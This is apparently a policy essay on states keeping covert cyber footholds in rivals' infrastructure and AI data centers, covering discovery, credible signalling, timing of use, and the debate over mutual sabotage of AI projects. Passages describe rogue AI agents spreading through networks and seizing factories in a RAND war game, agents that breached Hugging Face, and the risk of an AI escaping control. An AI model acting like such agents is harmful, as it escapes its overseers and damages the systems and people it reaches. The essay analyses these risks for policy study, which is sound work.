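In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had put code inside Russia's power grid and other targets. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* carries the opening of the article, in which American officials describe the operation as a warning to President Vladimir Putin. A warning works only if the other side learns of it, so Washington may have wanted Moscow to discover at least some of this access.

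Moscow's public reaction was mild. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called an American cyberwar against Russia a "hypothetical possibility" (TASS, *US cyberwar against Russia is hypothetical possibility, says Kremlin spokesman*). The Energy Ministry said it had received no information about attacks on the grid, which it described as highly secure. But The Moscow Times (2019) carried a report by the news agency RIA that Russia had uncovered attempted American cyber attacks on its infrastructure. Both versions suit a government that wants to look wronged but not weak, so neither is good evidence of what Russian investigators found.

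Some Russians wanted a stronger response. According to the NZ Herald, the arms expert Ruslan Pukhov told the newspaper Kommersant that Moscow could not leave such a direct challenge unanswered, and other commentators thought the news might prevent Putin and Donald Trump from meeting at the G20 summit in Japan. The two presidents still met there at the end of the month. Russia announced no retaliation, though it could have retaliated in secret.

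Two American officials also told the Times that they did not believe Trump had been briefed in detail on the operation, and Peskov raised this as a concern. A similar gap in what state A's president knew would be a serious problem for state B. If B's president called A's president about the foothold in the cooling plant, A's president might sincerely deny knowing about it. The denial would not reassure B much, because it could mean either that B had the wrong culprit or that A's leaders did not control their own hackers.

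The origin of the operation is more worrying than Moscow's response to it. American agencies had warned for years that Russian hackers were getting into American systems in similar ways, and supporters of the more aggressive American strategy considered a response long overdue. The United States discovered Russian access and sought its own, as Buchanan's theory predicts. The episode did not lead to war, but it left both countries with more reason to fear each other.

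### The American response to Volt Typhoon

The United States responded to Volt Typhoon's intrusions mainly by exposing them. Its agencies and their foreign partners published the group's methods, helped victims remove the hackers, and obtained court orders to delete malware from the routers the group had hijacked. American officials also raised the intrusions with China at the private meeting in Geneva.

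Sanctions have mostly concerned groups other than Volt Typhoon. In January 2025, the U.S. Treasury Department sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, for its role in intrusions by a separate group, Flax Typhoon (*Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group*). The Treasury has apparently not sanctioned anyone specifically for Volt Typhoon.

In December 2025 the White House dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, reportedly to protect a trade truce, according to Just Security's *America’s Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025). The plan seems to have been a response to the Salt Typhoon campaign. Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese company that helped facilitate espionage hacks* (2025) describes how the campaign broke into dozens of telecommunications companies to spy on about 100 political figures and officials.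 Governments weigh a cyber intrusion against their other goals with the state responsible, and in this case trade mattered more.

The United States has made its clearest threats about actual attacks. Vish (2026) notes in *Cyber Redlines and China* that it has repeatedly said it may use force against a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack. She thinks this has largely deterred states from such operations but has not stopped less severe ones. She proposes a new red line against access that has no value for espionage and could only be used to harm civilians. Under her rule, "mere presence is enough" to cross the line, whatever the intruder intends.

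Vish published her proposal during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The next day, on the flight home, a reporter asked Trump about Chinese code in American infrastructure. "You don't know that," he replied, then said it was very possible. According to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), he said he had told the Chinese that "we do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". He had just been talking about espionage, so he may not have meant that the United States keeps similar footholds in Chinese utilities. Still, he publicly treated the discovery of suspected prepositioning as part of normal rivalry.

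The table compares the three cases.

| Case | How the host state learned of the access | What it did | What it did not publicly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran and Nitro Zeus | From the press, after Washington had shelved the plan | Stayed in the nuclear agreement | Retaliate for the implants |
| Russia's power grid | From the press, and perhaps from its own investigators | Warned of cyberwar, called the grid secure and met Trump | Retaliate or break off talks |
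| The United States and Volt Typhoon | From Microsoft and its own investigators | Exposed the group, removed malware and complained to China | Use force, or apparently impose sanctions over this group |

Three calm outcomes are too few to show that discovery rarely causes a serious clash. If each discovery had a 50 per cent chance of causing one, all three would still pass calmly one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). But the cases do make it hard to believe that discovery nearly always leads to a crisis.

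The American response did not end the access. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi (September 2026), concluded that American attempts at deterrence had not changed China's behaviour, and that American cyber operations had disrupted individual campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity. One explanation, from the security company SentinelOne and quoted in Lawfare, is that Chinese strategists see attacks on civilian infrastructure as a way to keep the American public out of a war, and so as their best chance of avoiding military defeat. Sanctions are unlikely to outweigh that perceived benefit.

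A state that feared a catastrophic AI accident might be equally hard to deter. If A's leaders believed that their country's survival could depend on stopping a system in B, they would accept considerable punishment to keep their foothold, or look for another as soon as B closed the first.

### Why discovery could be dangerous

The most serious warning about discovered access concerns nuclear weapons. Leaders of nuclear states rely on satellites, radars and communications links to detect an attack and send orders to their forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, pointed out in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that many of these systems also serve conventional forces. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones. If an enemy attacked such a satellite to win a conventional battle, the United States might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

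Acton applied this argument to hacking in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020). He described three new ways in which a state might wrongly conclude that someone was attacking its nuclear deterrent:

- It could mistake spying for an attack.
- Malware could spread by accident from a conventional military system to a nuclear one.
- It could blame its opponent for an intrusion by a third country.

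The first is closest to the discovery of a foothold. Suppose B finds A's hackers in its early-warning network during a conventional war between them. A may only want to know what B can see, but B's leaders may fear that A could blind them at any moment and that they have to use their weapons or lose them. In Acton's argument, B's fear is enough to create this pressure, even if A's hackers can't blind the network.

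An ordinary AI data center is not part of a nuclear command system, so the argument does not apply to most of the sites A would be interested in. It would apply if B's armed forces also used the data center to analyse warning data or pass on orders, which A might not know.

Acton describes a possible disaster, and no known nuclear crisis has begun this way. His argument also concerns a conventional war already under way, so it gives little reason to expect a nuclear crisis if B finds A's foothold in peacetime. But even a rare event with such consequences deserves weight, and a few decades without one cannot show that the risk is negligible.

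### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

Researchers who study the historical record are less worried. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states and found that only 20 had engaged in cyber conflict, most of it limited. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Maness argued that cyber operations seldom force an opponent to give in, and that states use them mainly for spying, harassment and signalling.

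Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan tried to explain this restraint in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). They emphasise four features of cyber operations:

- *Secrecy.* Both sides can avoid acknowledging an operation, so leaders face less public pressure to retaliate.
- *Slow preparation.* A victim who wants to hit back with a cyber attack may have no suitable access ready, and tempers can cool while its hackers look for some.
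- *Limited damage.* Most operations hurt less than bombs do, so they give the victim less reason to use force.
- *Intelligence value.* As Lindsay also argued, a state that attacks may lose a useful source.

The Lonergans argue that cyber operations can even help end a crisis. In June 2019, five days after the Russian grid story appeared, Iran shot down an American drone. Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and the US military attacked Iranian computer systems instead, which let Washington respond without killing anyone.

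This explanation fits the past well, but widespread emergency access would weaken some of these features. The second feature depends on states having to prepare after they decide to retaliate. If A and B both kept footholds in each other's data centers, either could strike within minutes. The third would also be weaker, because a long shutdown of B's most important AI data center could do far more damage than the typical operation in Valeriano's data.

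Three other scholars, Richard Harknett, Michael Fischerkeller and Emily Goldman, argue that regular contact makes rivals safer because states constantly meet in each other's networks and learn which behaviour the other will tolerate. Their ideas influenced "persistent engagement", the US Cyber Command strategy of continually disrupting opponents' operations. On this view, the discovery of A's foothold would be another exchange from which both sides could learn.

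That seems plausible for familiar kinds of intrusion, because B has seen many spies and has some idea of how to respond to them. But a foothold kept for stopping an AI system would be new, and the first few discoveries would happen before either state had learned anything about the other's limits.

### Why the answer depends on the crisis

Healey and Jervis argue that the effect of hacking depends on the circumstances, which helps explain how both groups could be right. In quiet times hacking eases tension, because it lets a government respond to a rival without using its army, but in an acute crisis it can make conflict more likely. A cyber weapon depends on surprise and may stop working at any time, so a state that expects a war has a reason to use it early.

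Discovering such access makes the cybersecurity dilemma worse. Suppose A and B are close to war, and A's hackers notice that B has begun changing passwords at a cooling plant they have broken into. A now has perhaps a few hours to use its access before losing it. B's leaders know this, so they may want to strike first or shut down parts of their own network. In peacetime, A would probably let the access go and try again later.

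Circumstances affect how states react, as Israel showed in May 2019. During heavy fighting with Hamas in Gaza, the Israeli armed forces announced that they had stopped an attempted Hamas cyber attack and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. Hamas is not a state, and the cyber attack did not start the fighting, since Israel was already bombing other targets. But Israel probably would not have bombed the building over a failed cyber attack in a quiet month.

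Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, are more pessimistic about the peacetime record. They point out that great powers have avoided direct war of any kind with each other for decades, so calm in cyberspace may only reflect the general peace. They expect this calm to weaken as crises multiply. They compare cyber operations to the colonial rivalries that some historians think eased tensions between the European powers for about three decades before 1914, but eventually stopped doing so.

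They also distinguish between two kinds of rivalry. In a balanced competition, each side seeks as much benefit as it can get but does not expect to defeat the other. In a competition for dominance, each side tries to win permanently while showing some restraint. The second is more dangerous because losing would be so damaging that neither side wants to back down first. Governments that believe the leader in AI will dominate everyone else are competing for dominance, and would probably view an intruder in their best AI data center as part of that competition.

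Healey and Snyder give one example of a peaceful response that worked. In 2013 the Obama administration made Chinese theft of trade secrets a central issue between the two governments, and China later drastically cut back these operations. The comparison with prepositioning is limited, since stolen trade secrets are worth less to a government than an advantage in a possible war. *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (Harknett, 2026) responds to their criticism, and the debate continues.

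### What have the experiments tested?

Historical cases are few, so researchers have also asked people how they would respond to hypothetical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran survey experiments for *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) in which Americans read about an attack on the United States. The researchers varied whether the attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear but kept its effects similar. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyber attack, even if they thought it was about as serious as the others.

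Deaths can change how states react. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of cyber or conventional attacks on infrastructure. Among the cyber attacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained this support better than fear did.

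Both studies tested reactions to attacks. B's discovery would involve no deaths or damage, so public demands for revenge would probably be weaker still. But neither study tested how people would respond to a possible future attack. A government that expects to lose its military AI at the start of a war has a reason to act that does not depend on anger. The public also lacks the government's classified information and its responsibility for the outcome.

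War game players are closer than the general public to the officials who would decide how to respond. In *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017), Schneider examined six games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016. In five of them, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional fighting had begun, largely because they feared escalation. They also seldom retaliated when an opponent launched cyber attacks on the United States. This supports the view that officials, like the public, would show restraint. However, six games are a small sample, and the players faced no real losses.

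The most relevant experiment is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, in which 580 players formed teams that led a fictional nuclear-armed country during a crisis. Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit against the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, some learned both, and some neither. The researchers could therefore examine the positions of the access holder and the host state separately.

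Teams that knew their own system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the simplest version of the "use it or lose it" argument. But the vulnerability encouraged some to give lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or to automate the decision, and either could lead to an accident. Teams that held an exploit tended to become overconfident and plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

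This suggests that more of the danger from emergency access may come from A than one would expect. A's leaders might acquire the foothold in case of an AI accident, then take greater risks in an ordinary crisis because they believe they can switch off B's military AI. The experiment is an imperfect match, however, because being told about a weakness in a network is different from catching an intruder exploiting it. It also concerned nuclear command systems, where players had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

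None of these studies put players in charge of a country that had just found a foreign foothold in an AI data center. They give fairly good reasons to expect restraint after a limited cyber attack, but weaker reasons to expect it after a country discovers such a foothold.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise comes closer to an AI emergency. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in total. Seven were current or former senior government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

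In the first turn, a cyber attack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

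| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought the United States could not mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing to help it shut down networks. They therefore wanted to identify the attacker faster, and looked for measures that would make sense whoever it was, such as strengthening infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They leaned towards more aggressive options because they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

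In all four runs, players wanted ways to counterattack the rogue AI, from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a back channel for coordinating with Beijing, set up before any crisis. These goals could conflict if the infected data center were in China. Washington could isolate it with Beijing's help or through access that Beijing did not know about, but if Beijing discovered that access first, it might stop trusting what Washington said through the back channel.

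RAND's exercise did not test how states react to discovering such access, because no player found a foreign foothold and nobody represented the Chinese government. RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs and reported themes from observers' notes, so the results cannot show how often real officials would choose each option. They do show that experienced people can see why the same crisis might call for either preparing for war or cooperating, depending on one uncertain fact.

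### If B finds the foothold during the emergency

A discovered foothold could lead B to get that fact wrong. Suppose hackers or AI agents are disrupting B's infrastructure, and an hour into the crisis B's leaders give a 25 per cent chance that A is responsible. Their investigators then find A's foothold in the largest AI data center. With invented numbers, suppose they would find such a foothold 90 per cent of the time if A were attacking, and 30 per cent of the time if it were not, since A might be there to spy or to guard against an AI accident. The chance that A is responsible rises to:

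(0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 50%

B first thought A was probably innocent, but now thinks A is as likely to be guilty as innocent. If the real cause is an AI system, B may now refuse help from A, the state best placed to provide it.

The result depends on how common innocent footholds are. If B expected to find one only 10 per cent of the time when A was not attacking, the same discovery would raise the chance that A was responsible to 75 per cent. Widespread emergency access would therefore make each discovery less incriminating, but it would also make discoveries more common. It is hard to say which effect would matter more.

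B's reaction would also depend on what it learned first. If B already knew that an AI system had caused the crisis, its leaders might be furious about A's foothold but still have good reason to work with A. They might even ask A to use it. If they found the foothold before they understood the attack, A would look like the obvious culprit, and its explanations would sound like excuses.

B might also struggle to tell A's hackers from the AI agents. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents with the breach at Hugging Face. If foreign hackers had also been in the same network, investigators would have had a second suspect and another set of strange logins to explain.

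### Does the calm record carry over to an AI emergency?

States might show some of the same restraint in an AI emergency as in past cases, because a mistaken war would still be disastrous and both governments would face a common problem. The players in RAND's exercise recognised this once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. Panic is not inevitable, since officials in Schneider's war games hesitated to escalate under pressure.

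But in the peacetime cases, intruders had not yet used their footholds to do anything, and leaders had time to wait. In open war, the first is no longer true. *Changing China’s Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) describes how hackers backed by Iran attacked industrial controllers at American water utilities after fighting between Iran and the United States began in 2026. At least 12 states reported attacks in July, and some operators lost control of equipment and water pressure. In August the Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. Nobody has publicly established that Iran used footholds it had kept since peacetime, but the attacks make it harder for a host state to assume that hackers will leave civilian services alone in a war.

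An AI emergency could remove the second condition. After Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023, more than eight months passed before the American agencies published their full account of the group. During that time they could compare victims, consult allies and argue about what the hackers wanted, while water and electricity services kept running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems in hours. At that speed, B's leaders would have to decide what A's foothold meant long before their investigators could tell them, and A might be trying to use that foothold at the same time.

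## Would it help to declare that access is only for emergencies?

State A might hope to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding by telling state B what its foothold in the cooling plant is for. A could keep quiet, tell B exactly where the foothold is, or announce that it has emergency access in B without saying where. The choice affects both what B believes and how long A keeps its access.

### Keeping the access secret

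Secrecy protects the access but cannot reassure anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked. The machine deters nobody because the Soviet Union has not yet told the world about it. Real governments face a harder problem, because some military capabilities stop working once an opponent learns about them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States took years to recover some of that ability.

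If A says nothing, B's beliefs stay the same until B finds the foothold. A can then say that the access is only for emergencies, but it has just been caught, and a state preparing for war would have every reason to say the same. In the earlier example, B's analysts thought war preparation was seven times as likely as emergency access. Suppose a state with emergency access would always give this explanation when caught, and a state preparing for war would give it 90 per cent of the time. Hearing it would lower the odds of war preparation from 7:1 to 6.3:1 (7 × 0.9), so B would learn almost nothing.

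Secrecy can also mislead A's own officials. Green and Long write that the United States keeps its most sensitive capabilities in separate programmes that few people are allowed to know about, and that the few officials who know about all of them are very busy. A's diplomats could negotiate with B about AI safety without knowing that the foothold exists.

### Disclosing it in detail

A could instead tell B which account it uses, on which machine, and since when. B could confirm this within hours, and would then change the password and end A's access. B would also learn how A got in, which might lead it to other footholds that A obtained in the same way. If B agreed to leave the access in place, the two states would have a jointly agreed switch rather than hidden access.

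B might trust A somewhat more afterwards, since A gave up something that a state preparing for war would want to keep. But the foothold B learned about would no longer exist, and B would still wonder about any others.

Green and Long suggest that, before revealing a secret capability, governments weigh whether they could replace it and how easily the opponent could counter it. In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The United States lost little by doing so, because it had other ways to listen and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it expensive to change their communications. According to East German intelligence sources, the Americans also had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command. They kept it secret, since the Soviets could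 probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, similarly concludes that in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to reveal capabilities that they can duplicate and that the rival may not be able to counter.

A foothold that depends on a stolen password resembles CANOPY WING, because B can close it in minutes by changing the password. If A's AI systems could break in again within a day, A would lose much less by disclosing the foothold, but would also have little need for it.

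A could also wait until an emergency to disclose the foothold, then telephone B and offer to stop the coolant. This preserves the access until A needs it and lets B decide whether to accept the offer. But it would not reassure B beforehand, and B's leaders would learn of the foothold while they were also dealing with the AI system.

### Announcing it without saying where

The compromise is for A to state publicly that it can stop dangerous AI systems in B and will do so only if one escapes human control. Green and Long point out that opponents tend to disbelieve such claims without proof. Disbelief may be better for A, because if B believes the statement, it learns that its main rival can shut down at least one of its data centers. B wouldn't know which one and couldn't check the promise about emergencies, so its generals would have to plan for losing any data center at the start of a war.

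B would also start searching everywhere. In the earlier example, a foothold had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each month, or a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.95¹²). If the search reduced the monthly chance to 80 per cent, the chance of lasting a year would fall to about 7 per cent (0.8¹²). A would probably lose its access and gain very little trust in return.

B might even suspect that this search was the purpose of the announcement. Mahnken explains in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal part of a capability so that competitors spend money defending against something they only partly understand.

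There is some precedent for proving that a capability exists while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter these aircraft. A could similarly demonstrate its access by briefly slowing a pump in B's data center and lying about how it got in, but B would see the slowdown as an attack on its cooling plant. If B discovered the lie, it would also be unlikely to believe A's claim that the access was only for emergencies.

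### What makes a promise believable?

Scholars of international relations usually argue that a state with reasons to lie can make its words credible through a costly signal, an action it would be unwilling to take if it did not mean what it said. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that their citizens would punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by spending something in advance, as when they mobilise troops.

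Fearon studied how a state shows that it is willing to fight, whereas A wants to show that it is harmless. Sinking costs does not help much. An expensive foothold shows that A cares about having it, but a state preparing for war would spend just as much. Tying hands is a little more promising. A's president could publicly pledge never to use the access in a war. Voters might punish a president who broke that pledge in peacetime, but they would probably approve if A and B were already fighting.

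To reassure B, A needs a signal that costs a hostile state more than a peaceful one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his model with a simple game. Two states each choose whether to cooperate, without knowing whether the other is peaceful or hostile, and score as follows:

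| Outcome | Score for a peaceful state | Score for a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It takes advantage of the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other does not | −1 | −1 |

Let *t* be the chance that the other state is peaceful. If the states play only once, a peaceful state expects a payoff of 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from refusing, so it should cooperate only if *t* is above one half. At B's odds of 7 to 1, *t* is one eighth, well below that threshold.

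Kydd's solution is to play a smaller round first. Suppose the first round's scores are a fraction *α* of the second round's, and that both states start with the same level of trust. If *α* is very small, a hostile state will cooperate in the first round to set up a bigger betrayal in the second. It prefers to take its gains immediately once *α* reaches 2*t*. If *α* is too large, even a peaceful state will be afraid to cooperate, and with these scores that happens above 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*). For *t* = 1/8, the first round works as a test if:

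0.25 ≤ *α* ≤ 0.33

The first gesture has to risk between a quarter and a third of what is ultimately at stake. Kydd shows that some such range always exists, however little the states trust each other. This contradicts offensive realists, who believe that states have to assume the worst about one another. But at B's level of trust the range is narrow, and real governments would have to find it without a formula.

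Yoder and Haynes tested the model in laboratory experiments. Signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But players cooperated far less often than the model implies, low initial trust made cooperation much harder, and even the best signals left players quite unsure about each other. A and B would probably do worse, because the players could see whether the other side had cooperated, while B often could not see whether A had. *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's book, notes that covert operations can hide their scale, which makes restraint hard to prove.

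### Which signals could A send?

A could limit itself to AI computing, let inspectors examine its hacking operations, or give up footholds it has elsewhere in B.

| Signal | What a hostile state would lose | What B could confirm | What B could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of everything except AI computing | Access to ports, power grids and military networks | That its own searches have found A nowhere else | That A has no access the searches missed, and will not seek any later |
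| Accepting inspection | The secrecy of its tools and targets | Whatever A shows the inspectors | That A has no other tools, passwords or orders |
| Giving up other footholds | Those footholds | That they existed and no longer work | How many are left |

Limiting itself to AI computing is the easiest signal for A to send, so it is also the easiest for a hostile state to copy. In Kydd's terms, the stakes of the first round are too small, because a hostile state can still break into everything else later.

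Inspection has the opposite problem, because a peaceful state would be almost as unwilling to allow it as a hostile one. Arms inspectors can count missile silos, but a foothold may be just a password and a note about where to use it. To find footholds, inspectors would have to see nearly everything A's hackers do, including their spying on other countries, which even a peaceful state depends on. They could still miss a second team in another building.

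Giving up other footholds is probably the best of the three, since B can check each one and close it. Buchanan suggested similar steps for states in general, including releasing zero-days and supporting stronger encryption, as Slayton notes in her contribution to the roundtable by Nye and colleagues. When a state tells a software maker about a flaw, the maker can fix it for everyone, and the state loses a way into its rivals' networks.

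The difficulty is that only A knows the value of what it is giving up, so a hostile state could hand over footholds that it expected to lose next month anyway. Suppose a state with emergency access would hand over ten footholds 60 per cent of the time, and a state preparing for war would hand over ten stale ones 20 per cent of the time. One such gesture would lower B's odds of war preparation from 7 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. Three independent gestures would lower them to about 0.26 to 1, so B would think emergency access nearly four times as likely as war preparation. But B would also learn that A had been in thirty of its networks, which might horrify it.

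### Pressure to use access before losing it

Even if A sincerely intends to use its access only in an emergency, the risk of losing it could lead A to act too soon. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a mathematical model of when to act, which uses two probabilities to describe a way into a computer system. *Persistence* (*P*) is the chance that the way in will still work in the next period if its holder does not use it. *Stealth* (*S*) is the chance that it will still work after its holder uses it.

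The holder knows how much is at stake today but not how much will be at stake in future. Its best policy is to choose a threshold *T* and act only when the stakes reach it. If *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *w* is the value today of a unit of gain one period later, the access is worth:

*V* = *pG* ÷ [(1 − *wP*) + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

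In their example, a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. A gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now, and Stealth is half of Persistence. If the access has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving an unused year, the holder should use it immediately, even when the stakes are 1. If the chance is 80 per cent, the holder should wait for stakes of 3 or higher, and if the access is certain to survive, for stakes of 4 or higher.

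In the model, waiting is better if using the access is likely to destroy it, unused access lasts a long time, and the greatest stakes come from rare events. Emergency access fits the first and third conditions very well. A would be foolish to waste it on a minor dispute, which gives B some reason for comfort. But a general would save a foothold for a major war for the same reasons, so patience is not evidence of A's purpose.

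The second condition is less certain to hold. Axelrod and Iliev cited a finding that over three years, people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two popular web browsers. At that rate, a state could expect a secret flaw to last. Now that software makers find and fix flaws much faster, A has less reason to wait.

Suppose A's analysts see strange behaviour in B's data center and give a 30 per cent chance that an AI system has escaped control. On some scale, stopping a real escape is worth 100 to A and a mistaken shutdown costs it 20. Acting now is worth:

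0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16

Suppose also that by tomorrow A will know whether the emergency is real, and that a shutdown then would still be in time. If the access has a 95 per cent chance of surviving until then, waiting is worth 0.3 × 100 × 0.95 = 28.5, so A should wait. Then A's hackers notice that B has started replacing passwords at the cooling plant, and the access's chance of surviving falls to 20 per cent. Waiting is now worth only 6, so A should act today, even though it has learned nothing new about the AI system and still thinks there is probably no emergency.

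A military crisis can have the same effect, and so can A's own announcement if it prompts a search. Axelrod and Iliev's formula is less reliable in a crisis than in quiet years because they assume that today's stakes do not affect tomorrow's.

### What does MAIM propose?

The debate over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is about whether states should talk openly about sabotaging each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that the first state to build it might dominate every other state, or might lose control of the AI and endanger them all. They expect rivals to sabotage the project to prevent either outcome, and they expect states that understand this to hold back. They compare the result to nuclear deterrence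 and believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

They also think this deterrence needs maintenance. States should agree on an escalation ladder, a known sequence of increasingly severe responses. Their example has five levels:

1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights or quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyber attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
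4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to carry out these attacks to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes one for the start of something worse. They also want states to build large data centers away from cities, and to prepare more cyber attacks on AI projects so that they do not have to use missiles. The targets they mention include cooling and power systems, where A has its foothold.

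The paper recommends open threats to prevent misreading, but it also recommends cyber attacks, partly because some leave few signs of intrusion. If B's training run failed for no obvious reason, B could not tell from a published ladder whether A was responsible or how far A had escalated.

### MIRI, Wildeford and Delaney against MAIM

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that deterrence needs a red line the other side can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line. Abecassis answers that progress towards it is gradual, that the last stage may be too quick for anyone to respond, and that a foreign government would struggle to see it happening. The MAIM proposal would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat is not credible until a state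 can tell when someone has crossed the line, which requires the inspections.

Hidden access to B's monitoring logs would be one way out of the circle, so MAIM gives states another reason to acquire footholds. Abecassis prefers much earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centers. Other states could monitor these more easily, with less need for hacking.

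He also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and an attack would probably miss much of their hardware, which may be spread across several operators. This is a serious problem for a policy of keeping a rival from superintelligence for years. It matters less for emergency access, where a delay of a few days might be enough for B to regain control.

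*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence and finds that MAIM lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch and usually tell who ordered it, but they can't do either with a dangerous advance in AI. A state might also mistake a rival's threat of sabotage for a bluff. Or it might deter the sabotage with a threat of its own, as the United States tried to do in 2018 when it said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. If B made a similar threat after A announced its access, A might hesitate to use the access even in a real emergency.

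In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later tried to quantify the dispute, using the case of China sabotaging American AI. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). He treats the three judgements as largely independent, but acknowledges that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back.

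He also notes that people who favour MAIM might want AI developers not to adopt the highest level of computer security. If a rival can get in by hacking, it has less reason to send missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if leading AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. On this view, B should leave A a way in. But weak security would also help criminals steal the model, and perhaps help an AI system escape.

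### The defence of MAIM

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Intelligence services already spy on AI developers, and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that talking openly about red lines and responses would make this situation less volatile.

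They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet the American power grid has never been taken down by such an attack. If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. They think deterrence can also lead to cooperation, since states that can disrupt each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections.

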